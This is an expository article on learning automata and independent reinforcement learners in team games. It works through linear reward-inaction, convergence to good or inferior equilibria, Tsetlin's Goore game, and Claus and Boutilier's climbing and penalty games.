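# When a system of many locally rewarded learners pursues its designer's objective

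## What is a learning automaton, and what question does a group of them raise?

A learning automaton is a simple learner that chooses from a short list of actions. It keeps a probability for each action, picks one at random according to those probabilities, and raises the probability of an action that brings a reward. It has no model of its surroundings and no record of the past except these probabilities. Researchers in cybernetics and control engineering took up such devices in the 1960s. Learning automata need little computation, and mathematicians can often prove how they will behave.

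An engineer can also build a system out of several automata. Each one adjusts only to its own reward, but the engineer cares about what the whole system achieves. Whether the many small adjustments together produce what the engineer wanted is a mathematical question. The answer depends on which automaton receives which reward, on the size of each adjustment and, to some degree, on chance.

### A single automaton, step by step

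*Learning Automata* (Narendra and Thathachar, 1974), a survey for engineers, introduces the subject with a student and an unreliable teacher. The student picks one of several possible answers to a question, and the teacher says "right" or "wrong". Sometimes the teacher calls a correct answer "wrong" or an incorrect one "right". The student can rely only on the correct answer being called "wrong" least often, and needs repeated trials to find out which answer that is.

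An automaton in the student's place works in rounds. In round k it has a list of probabilities p(k), one for each action, adding up to 1. At the start they are usually all equal. The automaton draws an action a at random according to the list, the environment returns a reward r(k) between 0 and 1, and the probabilities change by the rule

p(k+1) = p(k) + b · r(k) · (e_a − p(k)).

Here e_a is the list that puts probability 1 on a, the action just taken, and 0 on every other action, and the step size b is a fixed number between 0 and 1. The rule moves the probabilities a fraction b · r(k) of the way towards certainty of repeating a. A reward of 0 leaves them unchanged, which is why engineers call the rule linear reward-inaction. *When can the two-armed bandit algorithm be trusted?* (Lamberton, Pagès and Tarrès, 2004) traces the rule to Norman's work in mathematical psychology and, independently,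 to Shapiro and Narendra's in engineering.

Suppose an automaton has two actions, each with probability 0.5, and b = 0.1. It draws action 1 and receives a reward of 1. The probability of action 1 rises by 0.1 × 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.05, so the list becomes (0.55, 0.45). In the next round, the automaton draws action 2 and receives a reward of 0.4. The probability of action 2 rises by 0.1 × 0.4 × (1 − 0.45) = 0.022, so the list becomes (0.528, 0.472).

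Action 2 became more probable in that second round even though 0.4 is a low reward. Under this rule, any action that earns a reward above zero gains probability whenever the automaton takes it. The rule favors a better action only because that action gains more on average. If x is the probability of the better of two actions, and d₁ and d₂ are the average rewards of the better and the worse, the average change in x over one round is b · x · (1 − x) · (d₁ − d₂), which is positive whenever x is strictly between 0 and 1.

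### Why a single automaton is only nearly optimal

The automaton drifts towards the better action only on average, so any one run can go the other way. Suppose the better action always gives a reward of 1 and the worse one 0.8, with equal starting probabilities and a large step, b = 0.5. In the first round, the automaton chooses the worse action with probability 0.5. If it does, the probability of the better action is multiplied by 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6, falling from 0.5 to 0.3. If the automaton keeps choosing the worse action, the probability of choosing it again rises to 0.7, then 0.82, and so on. The probability of never trying the better action in an endless run is the product of (1 − 0.5 × 0.6^k) over k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, or about 22 per cent. The full risk of settling on the worse action is higher, since the automaton can also try the better action a few times and still drift away from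 it.

A smaller step makes this much rarer. With b = 0.2, the shrinking factor is 0.84 and the same product falls to about 2.5 per cent. With b = 0.1, the product is about 0.065 per cent, or about one run in 1,500.

With a constant step b, the chance of ending on the worse action never reaches zero. For rewards that are either 0 or 1, Lamberton and colleagues proved that this chance is at least (1 − x)^(1/(b·d₂)), where x is the better action's starting probability and d₂ is the worse action's probability of success. They also proved an upper bound that goes to zero as b does. If the two actions succeed with probability 1 and 0.8 and both start out equally likely, the upper bound is about 10 per cent at b = 0.01 and 1 per cent at b = 0.001. The lower bound at b = 0.01 is around 2 × 10⁻³⁸. The researchers did not know whether either bound was the best possible.

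A smaller step b makes learning slower. When b is small, the process stays close to a differential equation called the mean dynamics. For two actions, the equation is dx/dt = (d₁ − d₂) · x · (1 − x), where one unit of time is 1/b rounds. In the example with rewards of 1 and 0.8, x takes about 230 rounds to rise from 0.5 to 0.99 under this equation at b = 0.1, and about 2,300 at b = 0.01. A solution of the equation never ends at the worse action unless it starts there, so the failures come entirely from the randomness that the equation averages away.

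Narendra and Thathachar recount that the early literature, including work by Narendra, missed this and reported linear reward-inaction as optimal, meaning that in the long run it takes the best action with probability one. Researchers argued that the expected probability of the better action must approach 1 because it rises in every round and cannot exceed 1, but a quantity can keep rising and still level off at 0.78. The scheme is instead ε-optimal, meaning that a designer can bring its expected long-run performance as close to the best as desired by choosing b small enough, but cannot make it equal the best.

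An automaton can avoid lock-in in other ways, though each has a drawback. It can also lower the probability of an action that brings a penalty, but Narendra and Thathachar class the linear version of this rule as merely "expedient", meaning that it does better than random choice but still takes worse actions some of the time. Another way is to shrink the step over time. Lamberton and colleagues showed that with a step of 1/(n+1) in round n, the automaton always ends on the better action, whereas a step that shrinks more slowly, like 1/√n, leaves some chance of failure.

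An automaton stuck on the worse action loses the same amount of expected reward in every later round. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore define regret in *Reinforcement Learning* as the expected reward lost by running a learning rule instead of acting optimally from the beginning. For some reward probabilities, the automaton's regret therefore grows in proportion to the length of the run, as *Regret bounds for Narendra-Shapiro bandit algorithms* (2015) points out.

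### Several automata, one outcome

Now put two automata inside a data system. One of them, the writer, saves each file in a new or an old format. The other, the reader, opens each file with new or old software. Neither observes the other's choice. A pair of choices in the same round, such as writer new and reader old, is a joint action. The engineer wants as many jobs as possible to go through, so the designer's objective, G, is the share of jobs that succeed under each joint action:

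| | Reader: new | Reader: old |
|---|---|---|
| Writer: new | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Writer: old | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Each automaton learns from its local reward, the number it receives after each round. The engineer may give both automata G as their reward, or give each its own reward, perhaps because nobody can measure G quickly enough. A group whose members all receive the same reward is a team, and economists call this a common-payoff game. For now, the two automata are a team with G as their reward.

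In a team, a mode is a joint action whose payoff no single learner can raise by changing its own action while the others keep theirs. The table has two modes, (new, new) and (old, old). If one automaton switches alone, the payoff falls to 0.2, from 1.0 at (new, new) or from 0.6 at (old, old). Both automata would receive more if they switched together from (old, old) to (new, new). The best joint action is always a mode, but other modes can have lower payoffs.

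Nash equilibrium is the wider notion, covering any situation, in a team or not, in which no learner can raise its expected reward by changing only its own behaviour. Behaviour here includes choosing at random. Both modes are Nash equilibria. The table has a third, in which each automaton picks "new" with probability one third. When one automaton does this, the other's expected reward is about 0.47 whatever it does, so neither can gain by changing. This payoff is lower than at either mode.

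The guarantee for a single automaton requires each action to have a fixed average reward, so it does not apply here, where the average depends on the other automaton's choices. If the reader picks "new" half the time, the writer earns 0.6 on average from the new format and 0.4 from the old. If the reader picks "new" only one time in five, the writer earns 0.36 from the new format and 0.52 from the old, and drifts toward the old format. Each automaton is part of the other's environment, and both are changing at once. A convergence theorem for teams relates the likely end points to the modes when the step is small.

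With a larger step, a group can stop at a point that is not an equilibrium. *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements. Part A* (2025) notes that this can't be ruled out for a constant step, even when all rewards lie between 0 and 1. The cause is the lock-in already described. With b = 0.5 and an even start, the writer could draw "new" and the reader "old" in every round from the first. Even a mismatch gives each of them a reward of 0.2, so each draw makes the same draw more likely in the next round. The chance of this happening is about 8 in a million, but a system with hundreds of automata has far more bad combinations in which it can freeze.

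### Where the field came from

The earliest models of this kind came from mathematical psychology, where they described learning in living organisms. The Soviet mathematician Michael Tsetlin brought the idea into cybernetics with *Certain problems in the behavior of finite automata* (1961) and *Finite automata and models of simple forms of behaviour* (1963). His automata stored no probabilities. The two-action version, as *The Tsetlin Machine* (2018) describes it, has 2N numbered states, half for each action, and stores only the number of its current state. A reward moves it deeper into its current half, and a penalty moves it back towards the other half. Tsetlin and V. Yu. Krylov studied groups early on, in *Examples of games with automata* (1963). Ginsburg, Krylov and Tzetlin then simulated a larger group on a computer in *Example of a game of many identical automata* (1964), including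 a "common cash" version that pooled the rewards. Gurvich later disproved the existing solution of these pooled-reward, or "common cashier", games in *Method for asymptotic investigation of games between automata* (1975). Varshavskii and Vorontsova had meanwhile replaced the fixed states with adjustable probabilities, and Narendra and Thathachar presented this kind of automaton to Western engineers in 1974, calling the results then available on games between automata "few and limited".

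Some of the field's newer examples involve AI services. *Hierarchical Learning Automata Without a Shared Reinforcement Signal* (Armstrong, 2026) considers a platform that routes each user request to one of several model providers. The provider then routes it to one of several models, and a further automaton picks the settings under which the model runs. Only the platform scores the result, and it does not send the score to the companies below it. Armstrong observes that they can work it out. Under linear reward-inaction with rewards of 0 or 1, the share of traffic that the platform assigns to the chosen provider rises after a reward of 1 and stays the same after a 0. The provider can therefore infer the score from the change in its own share, and the level below can do the same. All the automata on the chosen path thus learn from one common reward. The method needs the exact direction of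 each change, so the proof does not cover a provider that estimates its share from noisy traffic counts.

### Four ways to miss what the designer intended

Suppose the data system has been running for months and the engineer is unhappy with it. The fault may lie in the objective the engineer wrote down. G counts jobs that go through, so if the new format silently drops part of every file, a team that settles on (new, new) has reached the highest possible G without achieving what the engineer meant. Better learning would not help, because it would only make the team settle on (new, new) more reliably.

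Alternatively, G may be right and both automata may receive it, but the group may have reached an inferior equilibrium at (old, old), with a payoff of 0.6. Their rewards do not favour that outcome over (new, new), but if either automaton switches alone, the payoff falls, and they have no way to arrange a joint switch.

The pair can also end at (old, old) because the local rewards add up to a different objective. Suppose the reader still receives G, but the writer is rewarded for its own speed, receiving 0.9 for the old format and 0.5 for the new, whatever the reader does. The writer drifts to the old format, the reader then earns more with the old software, and G ends at 0.6 again. The final behaviour is identical to that of a team stuck at the inferior mode, so observing it does not reveal the cause, but an experiment can. If the engineer resets both automata to choose "new" nearly always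 and keeps the step small, a team in which both receive G will very probably stay there, while the pair with the speed-driven writer will drift back to the old format. For some sets of local rewards, theorists can write down the objective that the group increases in place of G, which they call a potential function.

Finally, the group may never settle. Suppose the writer earns 0.9 when the formats match and 0.1 when they do not, while the reader, whose reward counts the errors it reports, earns the reverse. Every match gives the reader a reason to switch and every mismatch gives the writer one, so the mean dynamics cycle. In an actual run with a constant step, chance will eventually freeze the pair at one of the four joint actions, none of which is an equilibrium. The smaller the step, the longer this takes. *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Weakly-Acyclic Games with Noisy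 Utility Measurements* (2025) describes the existing convergence guarantees for learning automata as holding only under restrictive assumptions about the structure of the game.

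## Where does a team settle when every member receives the same reward?

In a team, every automaton receives G itself, so any shortfall from the best payoff must come from how the automata learn. *Decentralized Learning of Nash Equilibria in Multi-Person Stochastic Games with Incomplete Information* (Sastry, Phansalkar and Thathachar, 1994) studies automata that follow linear reward-inaction, see only their own actions and rewards, and need not know that other automata exist. It proves that, for small steps, a team of these automata improves its expected payoff until it reaches a Nash equilibrium. It does not prove that the team reaches the best equilibrium, and often the team does not.

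### From one round to a differential equation

Each learner i, from 1 to N, takes action q with probability p_iq. Its expected reward from action q is h_iq when the other learners draw their actions using their current probabilities. Its expected reward before it draws an action is g_i, the sum of p_iq · h_iq over its actions.

In one round, p_iq can move in two ways. With probability p_iq the learner takes q, and p_iq then rises by b · (1 − p_iq) times the reward. If the learner takes some other action s instead, p_iq falls by b · p_iq times the reward. The average change over both cases is

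E[Δp_iq] = b · [ p_iq (1 − p_iq) h_iq − p_iq · Σ_{s≠q} p_is h_is ].

The terms with a minus sign add up to p_iq · g_i, so the right-hand side is simply b · p_iq · (h_iq − g_i). With 1/b rounds as the unit of time, this gives the mean dynamics:

dp_iq/dt = p_iq (h_iq − g_i).

An action's probability rises when it earns more than the learner's current average and falls when it earns less. Biologists call this the replicator equation, where p_iq is the share of a population of one type and h_iq is that type's fitness. Each h_iq depends on the other learners' probabilities, so the learners' equations have to be solved together.

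The equation ignores the randomness of single rounds, which is reasonable for small b, as a rough estimate shows. Over 1/b rounds, the average movements add up to an amount that doesn't depend on b. The random deviations are each of size b or less and partly cancel, leaving an error of roughly √b, or about 0.1 at b = 0.01 and about 0.01 at b = 0.0001. The 1994 paper makes this precise as weak convergence, meaning that over any fixed stretch of time, the probability distribution of the automata's whole path approaches the equation's single path as b goes to zero.

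### Where the equation can come to rest

A stationary point is a set of probabilities from which the equation does not move. Theorem 3.2 of the 1994 paper has four parts:

1. Every pure joint action, in which each learner takes one action with certainty, is stationary. Unused actions stay at probability zero, and the one action in use earns exactly the learner's average.
2. Every Nash equilibrium is stationary, including the mixed ones, in which some learners choose at random. A learner in equilibrium earns the same from every action it uses, so none of them gains on the others.
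3. Every stationary point that is not a Nash equilibrium is unstable. At such a point, some learner has an unused action with h_iq above g_i. If its probability is even slightly above zero, it grows exponentially.
4. Every strict pure Nash equilibrium, where each learner would lose by switching alone, is asymptotically stable. Any start close enough to it leads to it, because all the other actions earn less than average there and die out.

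The theorem holds for any rewards, whether or not the learners form a team, but it doesn't establish whether the equation converges. *Learning Equilibria in Games by Stochastic Distributed Algorithms* (Bournez and Cohen, 2009) gives a result for general games with the same condition. If the mean dynamics converge, their stable limit points are Nash equilibria, but the dynamics may not converge. For example, they don't converge for the writer and reader with opposed rewards, whose behavior cycles.

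### Why a team's payoff never falls

For a team, a short calculation rules out cycles. Let f be the team's expected payoff, given everyone's current probabilities. For any learner i, f equals the sum of p_iq · h_iq, and h_iq does not depend on learner i's own probabilities. If p_iq changes a little, f therefore changes at the rate h_iq. Adding up the changes for all learners and actions gives

df/dt = Σ_i Σ_q h_iq · p_iq (h_iq − g_i) = Σ_i ( Σ_q p_iq h_iq² − g_i² ).

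The last bracket is the average of the squares minus the square of the average, which makes it the variance of h_iq when learner i draws q from its current list. A variance is never negative, so the expected payoff never falls. It stops rising only when, for every learner i, h_iq is the same for all the actions q in use, and this condition holds exactly at the stationary points.

The payoff cannot exceed 1, so it cannot keep rising at a steady rate, and the path must approach stationary points. If every action starts with a probability above zero, the path can't approach a stationary point that is not an equilibrium, because near such a point some rarely chosen action would earn more than its learner's average by a fixed margin. The logarithm of that action's probability would then rise steadily, and the path would move away. A team that starts with every action possible therefore reaches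 a Nash equilibrium, which is Theorem 4.1 of the 1994 paper.

The calculation uses the common reward only to show that a single function f has h_iq as its rate of change for every learner. This usually fails when rewards differ, although Theorem 3.3 covers groups for which another function can replace f. The update rule matters less, since *Absolutely expedient algorithms for learning Nash equilibria* (Phansalkar, Sastry and Thathachar, 1994) obtains similar results for a wider class of rules. Under these "absolutely expedient" rules, a single automaton's expected reward rises in every round if its environment stays fixed.

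### Two automata and a dividing line

Give the writer and the reader of the data system slightly different payoffs:

| | Reader: new | Reader: old |
|---|---|---|
| Writer: new | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Writer: old | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Let x be the probability that the writer picks "new" and y the probability that the reader does. The writer expects 0.9y + 0.1(1 − y) from the new format and 0.1y + 0.6(1 − y) from the old one, a difference of 1.3y − 0.5. The reader faces the same comparison with x in place of y, so the mean dynamics are

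dx/dt = x(1 − x)(1.3y − 0.5) and dy/dt = y(1 − y)(1.3x − 0.5).

Both brackets are zero at 5/13, or about 0.385. If both automata start at the same probability, their probabilities stay equal, and 5/13 separates the starts that lead to (new, new) from those that lead to (old, old). A start at 0.5 is above 5/13, so the pair reaches the better mode and earns 0.9.

If both start with a 0.3 probability of choosing "new", the writer expects 0.34 from the new format and 0.45 from the old, because the reader mostly uses old software. The reader is in the same position. Each shifts towards "old", which makes "old" more attractive to the other, and they end at (old, old). The team's expected payoff rises throughout, from 0.417 to 0.6, but finishes a third below the best payoff.

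When the two starting probabilities differ, the dividing line is a curve. The ratio of x⁵(1 − x)⁸ to y⁵(1 − y)⁸ stays constant along every path of these equations, which can be checked by differentiating its logarithm. The curve therefore consists of the point (5/13, 5/13) and the pairs with x and y on opposite sides of 5/13 and a ratio of 1. If the writer starts at 0.6, the reader has to start above roughly 0.197 for the pair to reach (new, new). If the reader starts at 0.25, for example, the writer's probability of "new" falls at first, but the reader's rises quickly enough to reverse the fall, and the pair reaches (new, new).

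Hirota (2026), in *Payoff-Based Certificates for Convergence to Pure Nash Equilibria under Replicator Dynamics*, calls this effect compensation and uses it to build a test for larger two-player games. The test takes the payoffs and a starting point, and a positive result guarantees that the mean dynamics lead to a chosen strict equilibrium. When each player has two actions, as in the writer and reader's game, the test can recover the entire basin of attraction. In random games with more actions, it covers a rapidly shrinking share of the basin, so an engineer can conclude little from a negative result.

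Numerical integration shows that about a third of all possible starting pairs for the writer and reader lead to (old, old). *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games* (2014) proposes judging a system by weighting the payoff of each equilibrium by the volume of starts that lead to it. By that measure, this team scores about 0.8. An engineer who can choose the starting probabilities may do better than the average, and for this team an even start is enough. In other teams, such as the one in the climbing game, an even start leads away from the best joint action.

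### Tsetlin's Goore game

In Tsetlin's Goore game, any number of players each vote yes or no. A referee counts the yes votes and gives every player the same random reward, whose average depends only on the share of yes votes. The players can't see the count or one another. They have to find the right number of yes votes, but it doesn't matter which players cast them.

*Solution of Goore game using modules of stochastic learning automata* (Thathachar and Arvind, 1997) compares the players to the motor units of a muscle that has to lift a weight. Each unit contributes either a fixed force or none. Too few active units cannot lift the weight, and too many waste effort. The game can also be used to find the maximum of an unknown function g(x), for x between 0 and 1, from noisy measurements. Here x is the share of yes votes, so more players give a finer grid of x values.

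Thathachar and Arvind analysed the game for players that use linear reward-inaction. Let g_n be the average reward for a joint action with n yes votes. Near that joint action, a small disturbance in a yes-voter's probability grows at the rate g_{n−1} − g_n, and one in a no-voter's probability grows at the rate g_{n+1} − g_n. Both rates are negative, so the disturbances shrink, exactly when n yes votes give a higher average reward than either n − 1 or n + 1. Leaving ties aside, a joint action is therefore stable exactly when its number of yes votes is a local peak of g, even if another peak is higher. If g has a single peak, the stable points are exactly the joint actions with the best number of yes votes.

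The test used a function with one narrow peak, g(x) = 0.9 · exp(−(x − 0.3)²/0.01). Each player started at probability 0.5. For each number of players, the table gives the largest step size at which all 20 runs ended at the right count, and the average number of rounds those runs took.

| Players | Best number of yes votes | Step size b | Average rounds | Rounds × b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.2 | 84 | 17 |
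| 8 | 2 | 0.01 | 12,025 | 120 |
| 16 | 5 | 0.005 | 61,279 | 306 |

The last column converts rounds into the time units of the mean dynamics. Going from four players to eight multiplied the number of rounds by 143. A factor of 20 came from the smaller step, and the other factor of about seven from slower progress per unit of time. Twenty runs are also weak evidence for "no wrong convergence", because even if one run in ten failed, 20 successes in a row would have a 12 per cent chance.

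Part of the slow progress comes from the identical starts. If all players start with a 0.5 probability of voting yes, the mean dynamics keep their probabilities equal and lead to a mixed equilibrium. With four players, each then votes yes with probability about 0.25, and the expected reward is about 0.30, compared with 0.70 when exactly one player votes yes. Only the randomness of individual rounds can separate the players into yes-voters and no-voters, and a smaller step weakens its effect.

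Thathachar and Arvind sped up learning by replacing each player with a module of identical automata that share one probability. The copies play several games at once, and combining their results averages out some of the noise, which makes a larger step safe. With 32 copies per player, the 16-player game took 1,713 rounds instead of 61,279. Those rounds still contain almost 55,000 plays, so the method saves time but only slightly reduces the number of plays. In the four-player game, using more than four copies brought no further gain.

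Thathachar and Arvind's second test used a function with two peaks, g(x) = 2(x − 0.3)². The average reward is 0.18 when every player chooses no and 0.98 when every player chooses yes. Single automata took 23, 188 and 808 rounds for 4, 8 and 16 players, far fewer than in the first test. But Thathachar and Arvind counted a run as wrong only if it ended at neither peak, so a team that settled on 0.18 counted as a success. They did not report how many runs ended at each peak.

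Starting every player at 0.5 favoured the high peak. From there, one more yes vote raises the expected reward by 0.8/N, and the mean dynamics lead to a unanimous yes. Players who all start at the same value reach that outcome only if they start above about 0.23 with four players, 0.27 with eight and 0.29 with sixteen. If they had all started at 0.2, the same dynamics would have taken them to 0.18 in all three cases. The test shows that the automata reach agreement quickly but gives no evidence that they agree on the better option.

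### Can a team settle on a mixed equilibrium?

Theorem 4.1 guarantees a Nash equilibrium, which may be mixed. For the writer and reader, the point (5/13, 5/13) is a mixed equilibrium, and its expected payoff of 0.41 is below that of either mode. The 1994 paper showed that strict pure equilibria are stable but left the stability of mixed ones open.

Later work has largely settled the question. Bournez and Cohen draw on a known result that mixed equilibria are never asymptotically stable under the replicator equation, so learners can start arbitrarily close to one and still fail to converge to it. *No-regret learning and mixed Nash equilibria* (Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues, 2020) extended this to the family of learning rules known as "follow the regularised leader", proving that only strict equilibria can be both stable and attracting. A learner in this family favours the actions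 with the highest accumulated payoff, while a penalty keeps it from committing too early. In continuous time, one of these rules has exactly the mean dynamics above. *Survival of the strictest* (2021) extends the result to learners with partial information and proves the converse, that strict equilibria are stable and attracting with probability arbitrarily close to one.

An equilibrium that is not asymptotically stable can still attract some starting points, such as those on the curve through (5/13, 5/13). *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games* shows that in games with a potential function, which include all teams, the starting points that lead to unstable equilibria have a total volume of zero. An engineer who picks the starting probabilities at random will therefore almost surely avoid them. The Goore experiments show that an engineer who gives every player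 the same starting probabilities may land exactly on one of these points.

Even then, automata with a fixed step cannot stay at a mixed equilibrium, because any positive reward shifts the probabilities of a learner that is still choosing at random. The team may stay near one for a while, as the Goore players probably did.

Some designers want a mixed outcome, because in some games between opponents the only equilibrium is mixed. *Adaptive Learning with Artificial Barriers Yielding Nash Equilibria in General Games* (2022) criticises the 1994 method for missing such equilibria and changes linear reward-inaction so that no learner can lock permanently onto a single action. A team does not need a mixed outcome, because its expected payoff at any mixture is an average over joint actions, and some pure joint action gives at least as high a payoff as that average.

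### From the equation back to automata with a fixed step

Weak convergence applies over a fixed stretch of time as b shrinks, but an engineer fixes b and may run the system for years. A solution of the equation that starts with every action at positive probability can't converge to a joint action that is not an equilibrium. The automata can still lock into one, just as a single automaton can lock into an action.

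For this reason, Bournez and Cohen call the 1994 convergence result incorrect, saying that the process may converge to unstable stationary points that are not Nash equilibria. Their objection does not apply to the differential equation when every action starts with a positive probability, because the argument about the logarithm holds in that case, but it is correct about the automata. Theorem 4.1 describes what a team with small steps very probably does over a long but limited time. It does not guarantee where a particular team will finally stop.

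It is hard to prove that smaller and smaller steps are enough to remove the problem, because two standard theorems do not apply, as Hopkins and Posch (2003) show in *Attainability of Boundary Points under Reinforcement Learning*. The first theorem is that a learning process with steps of order 1/n ends at the global attractor of its mean dynamics, the point to which every start leads. The mean dynamics here have no such point, because an action with probability zero stays at zero. The second is that random noise pushes a process away from unstable points. Near a pure joint action, however, the learners almost always repeat themselves, so the noise fades. Hopkins and Posch list several published proofs that relied on one of these theorems where it did not apply.

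They illustrate the danger with two players who each receive 2 for choosing U and 1 for choosing D, whatever the other does. The equation leads to U from every start where both actions are possible. But under a rule by the economist Brian Arthur, the players can end up choosing D forever. The rule's steps shrink roughly like 1/(C·n) for a constant C, and this can happen if C is below 1. After n rounds of only D, a player's probability of choosing U has shrunk roughly like n^(−1/C). For C below 1, the sum of these probabilities over all rounds is finite, so there is a positive chance that the player never tries U again.

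A rule popularized by the economists Alvin Roth and Ido Erev avoids this. Each learner keeps a running total for every action, adds each reward to the total of the action that earned it, and chooses actions in proportion to their totals. This is equivalent to linear reward-inaction with a step equal to one over the learner's grand total. After a long run of D, the probability of U shrinks only like 1/n. The sum of 1/n grows without limit, so the learner is certain to try U again. Hopkins and Posch proved that in two-player teams without coincidental ties, such learners reach a pure Nash equilibrium, which for a team is a mode, with probability one, provided that all rewards are positive and every action starts with a positive total. However, the learners change more slowly as their totals grow, which is a drawback if the environment changes later.

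Bournez and Cohen found another remedy, which also gives an estimate of the time needed. In their scheme, all learners act in every round, but only one, chosen at random, updates its probabilities. The expected payoff is linear in that learner's own probabilities, so under linear reward-inaction it rises on average by exactly b times the variance of the learner's h_iq, however large b is. If all learners update at once, the change includes an extra term of order b², which can be negative. To prevent lock-in, the updating learner sometimes makes a very small move towards a random action instead.

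They proved that a team of this kind will almost surely reach an ε-Nash equilibrium, where no learner can cut its expected cost by more than a fraction ε by switching alone. If F is the team's expected cost at the start and b is of order ε, they put the expected time at order F/ε. In their proof, the cost falls by order b·ε per round, so F/ε seems to be the time in units of 1/b rounds, which would make it order F/ε² in rounds. The theorem covers the first arrival at an approximate equilibrium, which may be mixed and which the team may soon leave.

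Chasparis (2017), in *Stochastic Stability of Perturbed Learning Automata in Positive-Utility Games*, kept the constant step and simultaneous updates and added trembles. With a small probability λ, a learner ignores its list and picks an action uniformly at random. The team then cannot stay at any joint action forever, so Chasparis studied the share of time the process spends in each region over an endless run. When all rewards are positive, that time concentrates on pure joint actions as the trembles become rare. In coordination games such as the writer's and reader's, it concentrates on the pure Nash equilibria, for any number of players and actions. Chasparis proved this without a potential function. Earlier proofs for automata with trembles needed one, along with conditions that, according to *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements. Part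 A*, nobody can check in practice for more than two players.

The result does not specify how the team divides its time among the equilibria. For the writer and reader, it is consistent with the team spending nearly all its time at 0.9 or nearly all of it at 0.6.

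## Why can a shared reward still lead to the wrong joint choice?

From an even start, the writer and the reader reached their better mode. In some teams an even start leads away from it. The standard example is the climbing game, which Claus and Boutilier (1998) introduced in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*. Two learners each choose a, b or c, and both receive the payoff in the table:

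| | Column: a | Column: b | Column: c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row: a | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Row: b | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Row: c | 0 | 0 | 5 |

A central planner choosing the joint action would have nine options with fixed payoffs and would soon find (a, a), worth 11. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, points out that the game reduces to a single decision problem for such a planner but not for independent learners, which treat each other as part of the environment.

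If both learners start by choosing at random, the row learner's average reward is (11 − 30 + 0)/3, or about −6.3, for a, about −5.7 for b and about 1.7 for c. The column learner's averages are −6.3, −7.7 and 3.7. Both therefore shift towards c and away from a, the action both must choose to get 11. Even if the column learner never chose c, a would be the row learner's best action only if the column learner chose it more than 73 per cent of the time.

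Learners can settle on an inferior equilibrium because its actions do better against an arbitrary partner. Wei and Luke (2016), in *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*, call this relative overgeneralisation, a name they take from Wiegand's 2004 work on evolutionary algorithms. It can happen without large penalties. In one of their examples, the rows of the reward matrix are (10, 0, 0), (0, 5, 6) and (0, 6, 7). Against a random partner, the average rewards for the three actions are about 3.3, 3.7 and 4.3, so the learners tend towards the joint action with reward 7 rather than the one with reward 10.

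Wei and Luke add that the problem needs at least three actions per learner. A short calculation supports this for two learners that each have two actions and start by choosing them equally often. Let A be the payoff of the best joint action, x the payoff if only the row learner switches, y the payoff if only the column learner switches, and B the payoff if both do. Switching has the higher average payoff for the row learner if A + y < x + B, and for the column learner if A + x < y + B. Adding the two inequalities gives A < B, which is impossible because A is the highest payoff, so the averages can mislead at most one of the learners.

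### Where the learners end up

The learners in Claus and Boutilier's experiments were Q-learners, which store an estimated value for each action instead of a probability. After taking an action and receiving a reward r, a Q-learner adds λ · (r − Q) to that action's estimate Q, where λ is a learning rate between 0 and 1. It chooses an action with probability proportional to e^(Q/T), where T is called the temperature. At a high temperature the choices are nearly random, and as T falls the learner increasingly takes the action with the highest estimate.

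In the climbing game, the pair first settled on (c, c), which is worth 5 but is not an equilibrium. The row learner kept exploring, found that b earns 6 against c, and switched. The column learner then found that b earns 7 against b, and switched too. This climb from 5 to 6 to 7, which gives the game its name, stops at (b, b), an inferior mode like the writer and reader's (old, old).

The mean dynamics of learning automata follow the same route. Adding 30 to every payoff and dividing by 41 puts the rewards between 0 and 1. In a numerical integration from an even start, both learners' probability of a falls throughout, and the pair passes close to (b, c) on its way to (b, b). The column learner's probability of b drops to about 6 in 10,000 before it recovers. An automaton with a step size of 0.01 that reached this low point would have less than one chance in ten of ever trying b again. Real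 automata would therefore often get stuck at a payoff of 6 or 5, below even that of the inferior equilibrium, unless the step were far smaller.

Claus and Boutilier proved that their Q-learners reach an equilibrium with probability approaching one, provided that exploration fades out but every action is still tried infinitely often. They doubted the practical value of this guarantee. Exploration has to fade for the learners to settle, but as it fades, each further move toward an equilibrium takes longer. The learning rate also shrinks, so a learner needs more and more experience to overturn an early estimate.

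### Seeing the partner's choices

Claus and Boutilier tested whether learners make the wrong joint choice because they are ignorant of each other. They compared independent learners with joint-action learners, which observe the partner's choices and keep a separate estimate for every joint action. In their first game, an easy one, two learners each chose between two actions and received 10 if their choices matched and 0 otherwise. Averaged over 100 trials of 50 rounds, both kinds learned to coordinate quickly, and the joint-action learners did only somewhat better.

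A joint-action learner keeps a table of values for joint actions, but it chooses only its own action. It therefore values each of its actions by averaging over the partner's actions, weighted by how often the partner has taken each one in the past. In the climbing game, a row learner that knew all nine payoffs exactly would still value action a at −6.3 while its partner chose at random. The independent learner arrives at the same average without the table.

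The extra information can even slow a pair down. After the row learner moves from c to b, the column learner's record is still mostly rounds in which its partner chose c, so it needs to see b many times before it follows. Claus and Boutilier report that limiting the record to recent rounds helped in their first experiments.

They studied the effect of risk in a second game, the penalty game, where k is zero or negative:

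| | Column: a | Column: b | Column: c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row: a | 10 | 0 | k |
| Row: b | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Row: c | k | 0 | 10 |

The two best joint actions, (a, a) and (c, c), each give a reward of 10, and the safe equilibrium (b, b) gives 2. If one agent plays a and the other plays c, both receive a penalty k. Against a random partner, a and c each average (10 + k)/3 and b averages 2/3, so b looks best once k is below −8. Claus and Boutilier ran 100 trials at each of a range of penalties between 0 and −100. The larger the penalty, the less often the joint-action learners reached a reward of 10, and they report that independent learners show the same general pattern.

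A joint-action learner does have the information to do better, since its table includes the payoff of 10. The second half of the 1998 paper tests three ways of using that information, with k = −10. The "optimistic" rule values each action by the best payoff it could bring if the partner cooperated. It did badly because a and c both look worth 10, and two learners that choose between them at random earn 10 half the time and −10 the other half, an average of zero. The "weighted" rule multiplies the best payoff by the estimated probability that the partner will play its part, and pairs using it reached a payoff of 10 every time. The third rule takes the plain average of an action's best payoff and its expected payoff. Pairs using it also reached 10 every time, and they lost less along the way. Claus and Boutilier called the experiments preliminary and drew few formal conclusions from them.

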